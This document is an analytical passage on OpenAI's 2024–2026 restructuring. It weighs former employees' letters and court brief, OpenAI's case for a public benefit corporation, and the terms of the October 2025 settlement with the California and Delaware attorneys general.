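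One of their two requests was that the attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI, and the letter lists thirteen questions to ask. These include what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024; whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring; and whether any director would receive shares in the new company.

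The other request was to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. The signatories wanted stronger oversight than the existing arrangement provided, because that arrangement had not prevented OpenAI's management from trying to dismantle it. They asked for a board on which most members had no financial interest in the company, and which had enough staff and money to oversee thousands of employees. They also wrote that any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring should be removed.

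### How far the founding documents support this

OpenAI's articles of incorporation support the signatories' account of its purpose well. The passages they quote are about who should benefit from AGI, and do not require OpenAI to be the one that builds it. OpenAI adopted this version of the articles in April 2020, a year after it set up the capped-profit company, so the nonprofit already controlled a business when it adopted this wording.

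However, the same passages do not mention control. For their argument about control, the signatories rely on the Charter, company announcements, Senate testimony and interviews, and it is uncertain how much of this a court would consider. They explain in a footnote that Delaware courts look beyond the text of a company's articles only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. A Delaware judge could therefore find the purpose clear, ignore the quotations from Altman and Brockman, and conclude that the articles leave the choice of means to the directors.

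Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had considered similar evidence in Musk's case a month earlier. She called his early emails with Altman "highly suggestive" but not enough alone to show that he was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She was deciding whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, not what the articles require. Still, her caution suggests a court might not treat statements by OpenAI's leaders as binding promises about its structure.

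The Charter also offers OpenAI some support, since it commits the organization to staying on the "cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI could stay there only by issuing ordinary shares, its directors could argue that the change served the mission. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its founders had seen a charity as "the most effective vehicle" for the mission, which implies that a different vehicle might later work better. The signatories' strongest answer is *Oberly v. Kirby*, but quotations from 2019 cannot establish whether giving up control clearly threatened the mission, which is a question of fact.

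### Whether no price is enough

The signatories accept that money could in principle buy influence over how companies develop AGI, but they argue that no sum could now buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. This is plausible, because nobody was offering to sell a controlling interest in another leading AI company, and other shareholders could outvote a minority investor.

Obsolete, although sympathetic to the letter, suggests an alternative to controlling one company. A truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion could try to influence AGI by lobbying for binding national and international safeguards. OpenAI is only one developer, and others could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. Laws that applied to every company might do more for humanity than control of a single one. The signatories' conclusion therefore depends both on the purpose and on a judgment that money spent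 on research, lobbying or regulation would achieve less than control.

The value of the nonprofit's control over OpenAI depends partly on how well the nonprofit would use it. Its board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anyone who concludes from this that the board could not act against management in a crisis should value its control less. The signatories anticipate part of this objection. They concede that OpenAI's record could be taken as evidence that its structure was not working, but reply that the remedy is to enforce the commitment, which is why they asked for a stronger board. This makes their case more coherent, but it also means they were defending the control they hoped the nonprofit would exercise as much as the control it had exercised so far.

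A more modest argument would have been enough to oppose the December plan. Even someone who believed the nonprofit could sell its control at the right price could object that it was getting nothing in return. OpenAI was offering shares that the nonprofit had largely already earned, to be spent on other causes rather than on an independent campaign for AI regulation.

The signatories also concede in a footnote that they do not consider it impossible "in principle" for a commercial company to build AGI responsibly. They object that OpenAI had bound itself to a higher standard, benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to drop the structure under the pressure it was meant to resist. This objection makes legal sense, since attorneys general enforce the purpose a charity has adopted. But the letter therefore gives no reason to convert Anthropic or any other company into a nonprofit, and the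 concession weakens the suggestion that nonprofit control is necessary for AGI to go well.

### The letter of May 12, 2025

A week after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, five people responded with a second letter to the attorneys general, published by Not For Private Gain (2025). Hedley was the only insider among them. The others were Dorff, Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI.

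They called the announcement a possible "step in the right direction" and said they were encouraged that the nonprofit's board was listening to outsiders. But OpenAI had not explained what control would mean. It had said only that the nonprofit would be a "large shareholder", and press reports suggested OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors. The five therefore assessed what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI promised nothing more, and found three gaps.

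The insiders' most important argument was that the change would weaken the company's duty to its mission. The existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, while a PBC's directors would only have to balance the two. The five added that they knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

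Second, the nonprofit would lose the power to manage the company directly, which it held through its wholly owned entity, OpenAI GP LLC. As a controlling shareholder, it could do little more than choose the directors and vote on major transactions.

The third gap followed from the other two, because the attorneys general would no longer be able to make the nonprofit's directors do anything the directors had lost the power to do.

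Even a right to dismiss the PBC's directors might not close these gaps, according to a footnote in the letter. Suppose the directors decide that their duty to shareholders requires them to release a profitable product, and the nonprofit replaces them because it considers the product unsafe. The new directors would have the same facts and the same duty to balance profit against the mission, so they might have to make the same decision.

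This argument identifies a real weakness but probably overstates it. The balancing duty is so easy to satisfy that the law would rarely force directors who cared more about safety to release the product, but it would also rarely force anyone to hold it back. The mission would therefore depend on whom the nonprofit appointed and whether it was willing to replace them.

To fix this, the five asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to write a primary duty to the mission and the Charter into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. They also wanted OpenAI to make that duty enforceable, either by giving the nonprofit stronger powers, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or by creating another form of oversight at least as independent and robust as that of the attorneys general.

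These requests were narrower than those in April, when the signatories had asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring and preserve the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. In May, the five were prepared to accept a PBC under the right conditions. They still objected to ending the caps and giving AGI to investors, which they wrote could transfer extraordinary wealth and power away from the public. But they left both objections out of their requests to concentrate on the duty to the mission. This was a reasonable priority, since a board with a binding duty to the mission could still decide to share AGI's benefits widely.

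### What former employees told the court

The letters are mostly legal argument. The best evidence from inside OpenAI is in the brief that twelve former employees asked to file in Musk's case on April 11, 2025. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the April letter, represented them. Five of the twelve (Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry) signed that letter too, so seventeen former employees took part in at least one of the two appeals.

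The twelve had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, in technical and leadership roles. They said executives had repeatedly told them that the nonprofit's oversight was important to the mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). The structure also helped OpenAI recruit, especially among people worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. The former employees argued in their brief, quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, that the restructuring would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

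The former employees also argued that the stop-and-assist commitment needed nonprofit control. A promise to help a competitor is credible only if the people in charge would want to keep it when the time came. Shareholders who saw a competitor about to reach AGI would have a strong incentive to race ahead, perhaps with less attention to safety.

One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about what he knew of the agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company. He inferred from this that Altman was probably also insincere about the Charter, which he called a "smoke screen" that attracted and retained idealistic people without restraining the company. OpenAI did not respond directly to the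 allegations about Altman, but said that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

Markov's inference is much weaker than the brief's account of what executives told staff. Even if Altman had misled employees about their exit agreements, that would not show what he believed about the Charter. The declaration is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the public had less to lose from a restructuring that weakened the Charter. The twelve could answer that Markov was describing how OpenAI's leaders treated the commitment, and that courts or attorneys general could still have enforced it.

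Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. She was deciding OpenAI's motions to dismiss parts of Musk's case, a stage at which a court usually assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. She had accepted a brief from Encode earlier, when she was considering whether to halt the restructuring before trial.

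The ruling exposed a problem with this kind of appeal. The former employees' most distinctive contribution was their experience, but courts normally receive facts through witnesses whom the other side can question. One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, eventually became such a witness when Musk's lawyers called her at the trial in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she was one of three witnesses that day whose testimony suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

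### What only insiders could add, and what they left out

The brief partly shows how executives used the mission with staff, which outsiders could not learn from the Charter or Altman's Senate testimony. It suggests that people gave up other jobs because they believed in the nonprofit's oversight, so OpenAI gained something of value from the structure besides donations. However, twelve people who objected strongly enough to go to court are not a representative sample of OpenAI's staff, and many of their colleagues may have joined for the research or the pay. A promise made to recruits also does not necessarily tie a charity's assets to a particular structure. The brief is still useful evidence of how OpenAI's own leaders understood the structure before they proposed to change it.

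The April letter contains almost no first-hand evidence. Its footnotes cite court filings, company web pages, interviews and press reports, all of them public. Some signatories also gave their views to journalists, but these weren't always first-hand either. Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday that OpenAI was increasingly cutting corners on safety testing. He had left OpenAI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, so he was describing what he had seen from outside.

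Neither letter discloses internal documents. The May letter quotes a short passage from the for-profit company's operating agreement that OpenAI had already published, and notes that the full agreement was not public. This was a serious handicap because the agreement set out exactly which powers the nonprofit stood to lose. The five could only suggest that the attorneys general use it as a baseline for judging the new structure. Similarly, the April signatories had no internal estimates of OpenAI's future profits above the cap to offer, so they asked Bonta and Jennings to obtain them. People who had left years earlier may never have seen such papers, and others may have been bound by confidentiality agreements. California's attorney general, however, could order OpenAI to hand over the documents.

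The former employees also disclosed little about their own interests. The April letter gives the years each of them worked at OpenAI, but not their jobs, current employers or shareholdings. OpenAI responded that some of them now worked at Anthropic, one of its main competitors. The group replied that none of the ten former employees who signed the letter did, although Markov, who had signed only the court brief, was a researcher there. However, Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

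## OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI argued for restructuring in announcements in December 2024 and May 2025, a letter to California's attorney general on May 15, 2025, and its October 2025 announcement of the finished deal. In May it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but its reasons for restructuring hardly changed. OpenAI said that it needed more money than investors would give a company with capped returns, that a richer nonprofit could do more for the mission, and that only a developer at the frontier of AI could influence how AGI turns out. If those reasons support a plan that leaves the nonprofit in control, they don't show that the nonprofit had to give up control.

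### The need for capital

In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI compared its 2019 estimate that building AGI would take $10 billion with the hundreds of billions that large companies were by then investing in AI. Five months later, OpenAI published its new plan with a letter in which Altman told staff that the company itself needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Unlike the 2019 estimate, these sums include the cost of running models for customers. Altman wrote that people wanted far more AI than OpenAI could supply, and that serving them was one of the most direct ways to fulfill its mission.

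The May 15 letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), gives more detail. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI had no profitable business to draw on. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. In the letter, OpenAI's lawyers put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which is hard to believe because OpenAI says it had raised only about $1.2 billion in donations and investment by the end of 2019.

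Under the 2019 structure, someone who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Venture investors typically lose money on most startups and make it back on a few enormous successes, and a cap limits what they can earn from those successes. Investors would also get none of the financial benefit if OpenAI achieved AGI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had told them that it had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

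It is unclear how much the caps limited investors, because OpenAI did not publish the later ones. If an investor bought in at a $150 billion valuation with a tenfold cap, the cap would limit their returns only once OpenAI was worth about $1.5 trillion, ignoring later share issues. That fits Zingales's view that caps did little to constrain fundraising. But investors evidently cared about the caps, because they made their funding conditional on removing them.

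In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. A few weeks earlier, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) had reported, citing sources, that investors would receive convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. It also reported that the valuation depended on OpenAI removing the profit cap. If OpenAI did not remove the cap, the two sides would have to negotiate a new valuation, probably a lower one. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that some investors could also take their money back if OpenAI did not make specific changes within two years.

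Much more money was at stake in the next round, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a first payment of $10 billion in April 2025 and a second of up to $30 billion in December. The second would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, in this case first to investors and employees, up to their caps, and then to the nonprofit. Half of the $40 billion round therefore depended on restructuring, although Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap.

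SoftBank's condition was about profits, and its announcement does not mention ending the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI agreed in May to keep that control in place, Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank paid the last of its own share on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI needed to drop the caps, but poor evidence that it needed to end nonprofit control. Investors may have accepted that control because they did not expect the nonprofit to use it. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing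 has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure. Obsolete says this contradicts Bloomberg's report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both could be true. Some investors may have stayed away while others competed for shares in a company that had promised to restructure. OpenAI's own records would be the best evidence of how much money the caps cost it. The insiders' best answer is the legal argument that directors who accepted limits on fundraising to protect a charitable purpose cannot then treat those limits as a reason to remove the protection.

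### A richer nonprofit

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from the California civil-society coalition, estimated that under the old arrangement the nonprofit would get nothing for years and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future. The coalition meant this as proof that investors were exploiting the charity, but the estimate also supports OpenAI's case, because a charity in that position might benefit from exchanging a distant claim for ordinary shares.

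In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation planned to commit $25 billion across health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks, much as cybersecurity protects the internet. Taylor added that the more the company succeeded, the more the Foundation's shares would be worth and the more it could give away.

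Little of the charitable work in the December 2024 plan would have affected how companies develop AGI. Spending on AI resilience is closer to the charitable purpose, so this argument was stronger in October 2025 than when OpenAI first made it.

Brundage gave the insiders' best reply soon after the December announcement, when he warned that a well-funded nonprofit could leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", The Decoder reported. People inside the company decide how to test a model and when to release it, and grants to outside groups do not change those decisions. The Foundation's wealth now also depends on OpenAI's share price, which gives its directors a reason not to slow the company down. Whether grants can replace control is a legal question about the charitable purpose, and it is too early to know how much good the grants will do.

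### Influence at the frontier

OpenAI also argued that other companies would build AGI whether or not it did, and that whoever built it would largely determine how safe it was and who benefited. A charity that wanted a say therefore had to keep up with those companies, which was expensive. In the May 15 letter, OpenAI's lawyers traced this reasoning to 2018, when the board saw that better-funded companies with no commitment to safe AI would overtake OpenAI. They warned that AGI could end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities" that were not focused on the public interest.

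Legal scholars have criticized the restructuring more often than they have defended it, but Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, made the case for this part of OpenAI's argument on a Lawfare podcast with Hedley. He argued that if a new structure brought in capital and talent on better terms, OpenAI would be a stronger competitor, and "society could also benefit from that". This is only a possibility, and it does not show that OpenAI would use its strength better than the companies it beat.

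OpenAI's account of its competitors is inconsistent. In December 2024, it cited "vibrant competition" and other companies' work on safety as signs of its good influence. By May 2025, its lawyers were describing those competitors' growth as a threat to the mission. Both views may be right, but if so, a stronger OpenAI probably also pushes its competitors to move faster.

The insiders doubted that, without the nonprofit's duty to humanity, a lead for OpenAI would be any safer than a competitor's. OpenAI partly met this objection by keeping the nonprofit in control. The remaining disagreement is factual. The lawyers told Bonta that OpenAI had led the industry in safety since its founding, and the former employees disputed this.

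### What OpenAI told California's attorney general

The May 15 letter responds to the coalition's April 9 petition, not to the former employees' open letter. The San Francisco Foundation and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring and move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The former employees wanted the existing nonprofit to keep control, so OpenAI's objections to moving the assets do not apply to their request. But both groups complained that the nonprofit would lose control of OpenAI's core work and that a PBC's directors would have no duty to the public that an attorney general could enforce.

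OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company planned a "conversion" or proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Their denial was accurate on May 15, but on April 9 OpenAI's published plan was still for the PBC to "run and control" the business, so the coalition had described that plan correctly.

The lawyers were more specific than OpenAI had been ten days earlier. They said the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. Hedley and the four others had asked in their letter three days before for the nonprofit to have the power to remove directors. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, told Obsolete that it was still "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had.

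The lawyers also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had given assets to the capped-profit company in return for a stake of equal value, and that its board had obtained an independent valuation. They said Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI, since it had negotiated at arm's length and its only presence on the board was a nonvoting observer for less than a year. Obsolete questions this because Altman's threat to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft in November 2023 probably helped him get his job back, though that is evidence of bargaining power rather than legal control.

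The lawyers cited Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, to show that a charity may properly run a business with private partners. The comparison is limited because Mozilla's foundation owns its company outright, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit shares profits with outside investors.

The lawyers' most important concession was that the new PBC's directors would have a duty to balance the mission against other interests. Three pages earlier, they had written that investors in the existing company had clear notice that the mission took precedence over profit. They presented this change as greater accountability, while the former employees regarded it as the main loss. The two sides therefore agreed on what Delaware's PBC law provides but disagreed about whether a charity's directors could accept it.

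Twelve former employees who wanted to keep the 2019 structure had called it a "fundamental safeguard" in a court brief. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the phrase to show how well the 2019 change had protected the mission.

### Whether a PBC is good enough

Altman wrote in May 2025 that PBCs had become the standard form for AGI companies, and named Anthropic and xAI. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that xAI was a PBC that "does not have a charitable mission". If both statements are right, the PBC form alone gives little assurance of how a company will behave, and OpenAI's case depends on the nonprofit's control.

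The PBC form has some practical advantages. The corporate lawyer Marcus Wolter, with raising capital in mind, called it "still a better situation" for OpenAI in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New Corporate Structure Sets Up a Tangled Legal Future, Experts Say*. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professors Jens Dammann and Michael Dorff discussed the possibility that a PBC's board may be freer to refuse a takeover, though no court has tested this. Once directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they must usually seek the best price for shareholders, but a PBC's directors can also weigh the public benefit. OpenAI had reason to care, because Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. After May, however, the nonprofit could veto a sale, which was a more direct defense.

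In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt partly defends the October 2025 structure and judges it the most elaborate attempt by any frontier AI company to protect a mission. Goldblatt thinks the structure creates real friction but that its safeguards respond to the wrong events. Delaware designed public benefit corporations for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI already had a public purpose and used the form to make room for profit.

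Even Dorff, who wrote a favorable book on PBCs, joined Whitmer in arguing in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that OpenAI "must commit to more than what it has disclosed so far." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), a charity may abandon its purpose only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist in this case. OpenAI replies that it abandoned nothing, because the nonprofit and the PBC have the same mission. The two missions are worded the same way, but the nonprofit's directors have different duties from the PBC's.

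### Critics' motives and the letter about Musk

OpenAI also questioned its critics' motives. In counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a "relentless" campaign that included a "sham bid" for its assets. The next month, its lawyers told Bonta that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom stood to profit if it failed, had "sponsored a false narrative". The lawyers also said the coalition's legal positions echoed those of competitors.

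Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to PYMNTS, the office was also concerned about Musk's own aims for OpenAI's charitable assets.

The accusation is much weaker against the other critics. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained to Obsolete that OpenAI was implying the coalition's members worked with Musk while emailing them to propose a partnership. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had received no funding from OpenAI's competitors. Even a critic with a selfish motive can be right about the law, though motive matters more when an official has to take the critic's word about facts.

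Whether a few former employees speak for the people who built OpenAI is a fairer question. The lawyers pointed out that virtually all employees had supported Altman when the board removed him in November 2023, and called the coalition's suggestion that they did so for money "outrageous". An anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter disagreed, telling Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line" in a share sale at the time and that many feared the company would collapse. One person's account cannot establish why hundreds signed. But employees who supported Altman in 2023 did not necessarily support the restructuring that OpenAI announced a year later, and the number of employees on either side does not determine what the charitable purpose means.

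On April 6, 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's case, OpenAI made its own appeal to Bonta and Jennings. In a letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates (Reuters, *OpenAI urges California, Delaware to investigate Musk's 'anti-competitive behavior'*, 2026). Kwon wrote that Musk was trying to undermine the agreements OpenAI had reached with the two offices in October, and that his attacks would put AGI in the hands of competitors who "spurn any responsibility for safety" (The Hill, 2026). Kwon also accused Musk of trying "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026).

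Kwon was right that Musk wanted a court to undo an arrangement that two attorneys general had spent months negotiating. The claim about personal gain was weaker, since by closing arguments Musk was seeking up to $134 billion for the nonprofit and none for himself, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). As the owner of a competitor, he could still have benefited if the court had undone OpenAI's structure shortly before a stock-market listing. The jury did not settle the question of his motives, finding only that he had sued too late. OpenAI's web page about Musk omits this and says that jurors found against him after carefully weighing all the evidence.

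## The settlement of October 2025 and whether it was enough

The arrangement that Musk asked a court to undo rests on two documents. OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding with California on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents have nearly the same terms, and Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions by OpenAI in them.

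The only parties to the California Attorney General's memorandum are the state and the nonprofit, so many of its terms are the nonprofit's promises about what OpenAI Group PBC, a company it controls, will do. Renny Hwang, who signed for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating business.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation controls the PBC for as long as it holds the Class N stock. It has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, though ordinary shareholders have some power to do that too. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock if it chooses. Paragraph 7 lists six things the PBC cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

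- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that sets out its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for one class of common stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

Paragraph 3 gives the Foundation and the PBC the same mission. Paragraph 5 restates the duty that the Foundation's directors owe to that mission and to the public, and paragraph 6 commits the Foundation's board to carrying out its charitable purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to pursue the mission, a requirement that a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions". However, the Charter is not part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not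 For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop competing with a safer project would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally.

The most important term is probably paragraph 8. On most questions the PBC's directors balance profit against the mission, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. If a month of extra security testing would delay a model and cost the company $1 billion in sales, the directors may consider whether the testing would make the model safer for the public, but not the lost sales. OpenAI put this rule in the same article of the PBC's charter as the mission, so the PBC cannot remove it without the Foundation's approval.

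Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

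The terms on the two boards are less demanding. Within a year, one Foundation director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board (paragraph 14). Independent directors must form a majority of the PBC's board (paragraph 15) and fill its audit, pay and nominating committees (paragraph 16). Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties (paragraph 21), which the PBC's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers.

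Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is one of the stronger clauses in the memorandum, because a small charity could not otherwise check the work of a company with thousands of employees.

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17), which is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter (paragraph 18). The 21 days' notice in paragraph 19 covers a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the Class N stock and a move of either headquarters out of California. It does not expressly cover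 a sale of material assets or a decision to give up the Class N stock, although either could amount to a change of control. California may hire experts to review a transaction that needs notice, and the Foundation must pay for them (paragraph 20).

Two other clauses are looser. OpenAI will keep both headquarters in California (paragraph 1), subject to its directors' duties. It will also "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others (paragraph 12), which sets no standard that a court could easily apply. A month before the settlement, both attorneys general had written to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and called the deaths "unacceptable", according to Obsolete.

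A comparison published by Not For Private Gain in September 2026 shows that Delaware's statement has no clause on headquarters or on charitable assets in California. It also doesn't require notice of a move out of California. These differences are of local interest, and the terms on control and safety match. The documents differ more in form. California has a contract signed by both sides, while Jennings's office issued a statement after obtaining OpenAI's commitments.

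### A promise not to object

Bonta did not certify that the restructuring was lawful or good for the public. In paragraph 22 he agreed not to object to it, on the basis of what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise depended on three conditions:

1. Nothing material had changed that would make OpenAI's information out of date.
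2. OpenAI had left out no material facts.
3. The nonprofit's board approved the deal.

In paragraph 28 he added that he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and that he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none."

OpenAI needed the attorneys general to stand aside long enough for it to complete the deal, which it did the next day. California got promises with no end date, since paragraph 27 of the memorandum allows termination only if both parties consent in writing. But the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking them, so the state would have to take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, as paragraph 24 provides, and persuade a judge to order a remedy. The terms apply only to the two parties, so an insider who sees a breach can probably do no more than report it to Bonta.

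If OpenAI had withheld a material fact, Bonta's promise not to object would no longer hold, and he could in principle challenge the restructuring itself. A challenge would become harder with time, because investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into the new company and a judge would be reluctant to undo a structure that so many people had relied on.

Attorney General Bonta's best-known action against OpenAI since then is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which he filed against both the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas about its security incidents with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If a court finds this true, it would be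 a bad sign for a settlement that relies on OpenAI's own account of itself.

### The attorneys general's case

Bonta said in a statement from the California Attorney General's Office that the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that safety would come first. Jennings called the talks "a long and intensive negotiation" and said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Neither published a detailed argument for settling instead of suing, but the terms and the law suggest that the case for settling was fairly strong.

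The states might have lost, because *Oberly v. Kirby* offered support to both sides. The threat to the nonprofit's purpose was also less clear after OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. A defeat would have left the public with whatever OpenAI chose to offer, and it might have discouraged other states from challenging similar deals.

If a judge had blocked the restructuring, OpenAI would have kept its 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit had much more legal power but no duty to meet the attorneys general every few months or publish an annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain still argues that the restructuring is contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but accepts that the settlement could lead to more oversight in practice. The attorneys general can now point to specific promises; before, they would have had to prove a general breach of duty.

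Jennings's office put considerable resources into the review. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) reports that it hired the New York law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman to support Owen Lefkon, the state's fraud and consumer protection director, in the talks. Jennings's spokesperson said that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, approved of the result and called a PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond profit. His point favors a PBC over an ordinary company, but the insiders were comparing it with a company that had to put the mission first.

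Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the settlement "hastily arranged" and said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The charge of haste is mostly unfair. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final deal only on October 10 and 13, about two weeks before the signing, but both offices had been investigating for a year or more. Toberoff's second point is right in the sense that a promise not to object does not make a transaction lawful.

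A better criticism is that the attorneys general had options besides accepting these terms or suing. SoftBank could withhold up to $20 billion if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadline, so a credible threat of even a few months' delay gave the states a great deal of bargaining power. They could have held out for separate boards or a published valuation. Outsiders cannot know whether they tried.

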